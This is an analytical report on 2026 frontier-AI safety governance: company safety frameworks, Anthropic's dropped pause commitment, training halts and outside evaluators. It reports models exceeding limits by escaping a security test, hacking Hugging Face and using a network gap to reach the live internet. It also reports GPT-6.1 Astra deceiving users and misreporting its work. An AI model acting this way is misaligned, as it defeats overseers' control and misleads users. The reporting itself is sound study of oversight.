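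Altman thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because developers would then have less spare computing power for a sudden jump. He thought it might at some point be important to get independent review before training a new system, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increase computing power. He did not say how anyone would recognise that point.

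Gradual release teaches the public only about the models that a company releases. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gradual release could not have prepared anyone for this, because it happened during OpenAI's own internal testing. If a company uses its strongest model for research long before selling it, the public is also adapting to a system that is already out of date. OpenAI has since tried to close part of this gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers.

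OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, and use its judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation, within firm limits and under human oversight. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models need such judgement.

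This resembles what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, which was for an AI to work out what its programmers meant even if they had forgotten that some medicines are poisonous. But describing faithful behaviour in a document does not produce it. The Spec also deals with how a general agent should behave, not whether people would be better off with narrower systems such as Drexler's services. OpenAI had in effect already settled that question by making an automated researcher its goal.

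### If the model can do this, the company must do that

Companies set out their conditions for going ahead in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. Each is a conditional plan. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company must introduce specified safeguards before it goes further. Nobody has to predict when the ability will appear, which is a large advantage because forecasts in this field have been so poor.

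Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it activated the third level for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's plan was quite specific about the next model but left the fourth level and above, which would cover the models closest to AGI, mostly undefined. Anthropic hoped to fill in the details when it knew more.

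It also depended on tests that could show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and these were worse than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because knowing the biology is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

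Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every leading developer should take.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters and security | That individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
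| Help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on the threats | The same for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage its developer's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Report on its models, its monitoring and the overall risk | That its AIs will not do this |
| Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Log and check its critical development work, and get outside review | That even the strongest states, or its own chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe much more easily |

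The gap between the last two columns is widest in the bottom row, which matters most for AGI. It is also hard to tell when a model has reached that row's threshold. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to AI. This doesn't settle whether the threshold has been reached, because METR compared 2026 with 2025, not with 2018–2024, and did not attribute all of the increase to AI.

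OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous area needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical for cyberattacks. In response, it required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that many Astra jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them there, and that the largest planned training run of its kind was also on hold until there was more evidence of good behaviour.

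The framework slowed one model but hardly changed how much training the company did. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing for the company's other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If the Astra class had been using 100 units, it lost 59 and the other models gained 50. A 17% rise of that size means the others had been using about 293 units, so the total fell from 393 units to 384, or by about 2%.

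### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities grew faster than it could make them safe. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic wanted to change the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where keeping the promise might have become very expensive, so the decision was not forced by a test result.

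Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards at the higher levels. A RAND report had found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

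Yudkowsky heard this argument in 2002, and it is no weaker now. But each company can make it about the others. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has warned that its adherence may depend on what others do. If each company is careful only when the rest are, they are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or restraint can last.

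Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations once it has, or will soon have, a model that can double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and it cannot yet match theirs. Neither commitment applies when one careless rival is close behind. A promise to delay would be hardest to keep in that case, which is also the most likely one, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

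In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments by making the change, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of hurrying to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such AI or that it could put too much power in a few hands. The centre also objects to the February change and accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.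 The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, along with people who want AI to advance faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei published an essay that bears on the charge, though he may not have meant it as a reply. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants the industry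 to slow down, and he would extend Anthropic's delay if safety has not improved enough by January.

Anthropic delayed even though neither condition in version 3.0 obviously applied, which is awkward for both sides. Critics who expected the company to do nothing that would interfere with business were wrong, at least this once. (Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose by almost 16% that day.) However, if Anthropic slows down because its leaders think it should, and not because a published rule requires it, outsiders cannot tell what it will do next time, and rivals will find it harder to match its restraint.

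### OpenAI stops training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to ask a public chatbot on the live internet for help with its task. OpenAI stopped that run, then stopped all training and testing of its most capable models and all use of them with tools.

The halt followed from a written plan. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough to carry out. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that the argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring that would detect any successful attempt. When the first assumption failed, the argument no longer held. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming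 that the gap was closed and testing the system further for weaknesses. It also decided not to continue training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised its behaviour.

OpenAI appears to have responded more slowly than its own rules required. In August the company had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. In September the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If this alert was of the highest priority, they missed the limit by two hours. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this does not reduce the time staff take to give the order.

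OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, now without any live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in the wider search for weaknesses, the company's testing agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service it had left connected. OpenAI will keep the ban until better safeguards justify loosening it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would look like.

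California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blaming a culture that put growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI doesn't claim that its safety cases are as good as they should be. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the halt, says that some such documentation should be compulsory before anyone continues a leading training run, but treats a full safety case, like those used for aircraft or nuclear power, as a goal.

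### A model that missed the bar

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond authorised tasks without checking first. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

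The decision was expensive because OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. A company that treated its safety tests as a formality would probably have found a way to pass this one. The September halt depended on an accident, but this time OpenAI tested for a problem, found it and acted before customers had access to the model.

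But the decision affected the product more than the research. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI meant to keep the underlying model and train it further, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI also decides for itself how safe a model must be before release. Florida's attorney general, who had sued the company in June, was already asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

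### Who checks the companies' promises?

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, but not to drop a finding just because it is unfavourable.

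In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them much less than Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised, and getting no good answer.

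California law holds the largest developers to some of their promises. SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and allows a fine of up to $1 million when they break it. But a developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public.

Companies can also keep their bolder promises out of the documents that the law covers. Anthropic meets the legal requirements in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that once contained its promise to pause. OpenAI (2026) likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework for the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Companies have a sensible reason to do this, since they would set fewer ambitious goals if each one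 risked a fine. But it also lets them drop their most ambitious promises, usually with few legal consequences.

### One company and the whole field

OpenAI plans much of its work. It has research goals with dates, a description of how its models should behave, and a review before each stage. It also improvises a lot, because its models keep doing things it did not foresee. For example, the rule against live internet access, now one of its most important, was a response to accidents and was not in the 2023 framework. Anthropic works in much the same way but sets fewer dates. This mixture is a reasonable way to plan a project when nobody understands the technology well, as long as the mistakes stay small enough to correct.

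The field as a whole is still developing AGI ad hoc. The companies have no agreed goal, and no agreed test result that would make them all stop. They do now talk about coordination, and in August they signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together and for governments to change the incentives, so that safety keeps up with what AI can do, and promises concrete proposals soon. Altman had raised the idea of an agreed limit more than three years earlier.

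KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists accidents in 2026 in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems. Each company investigated its own case and chose its own response.

As a result, the companies have slowed down at different times. In late September, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model, when OpenAI had already been training again for weeks. Each delay may have made one company's models safer, but it gave people outside the companies no extra time to decide what they wanted, because another company was still moving ahead.
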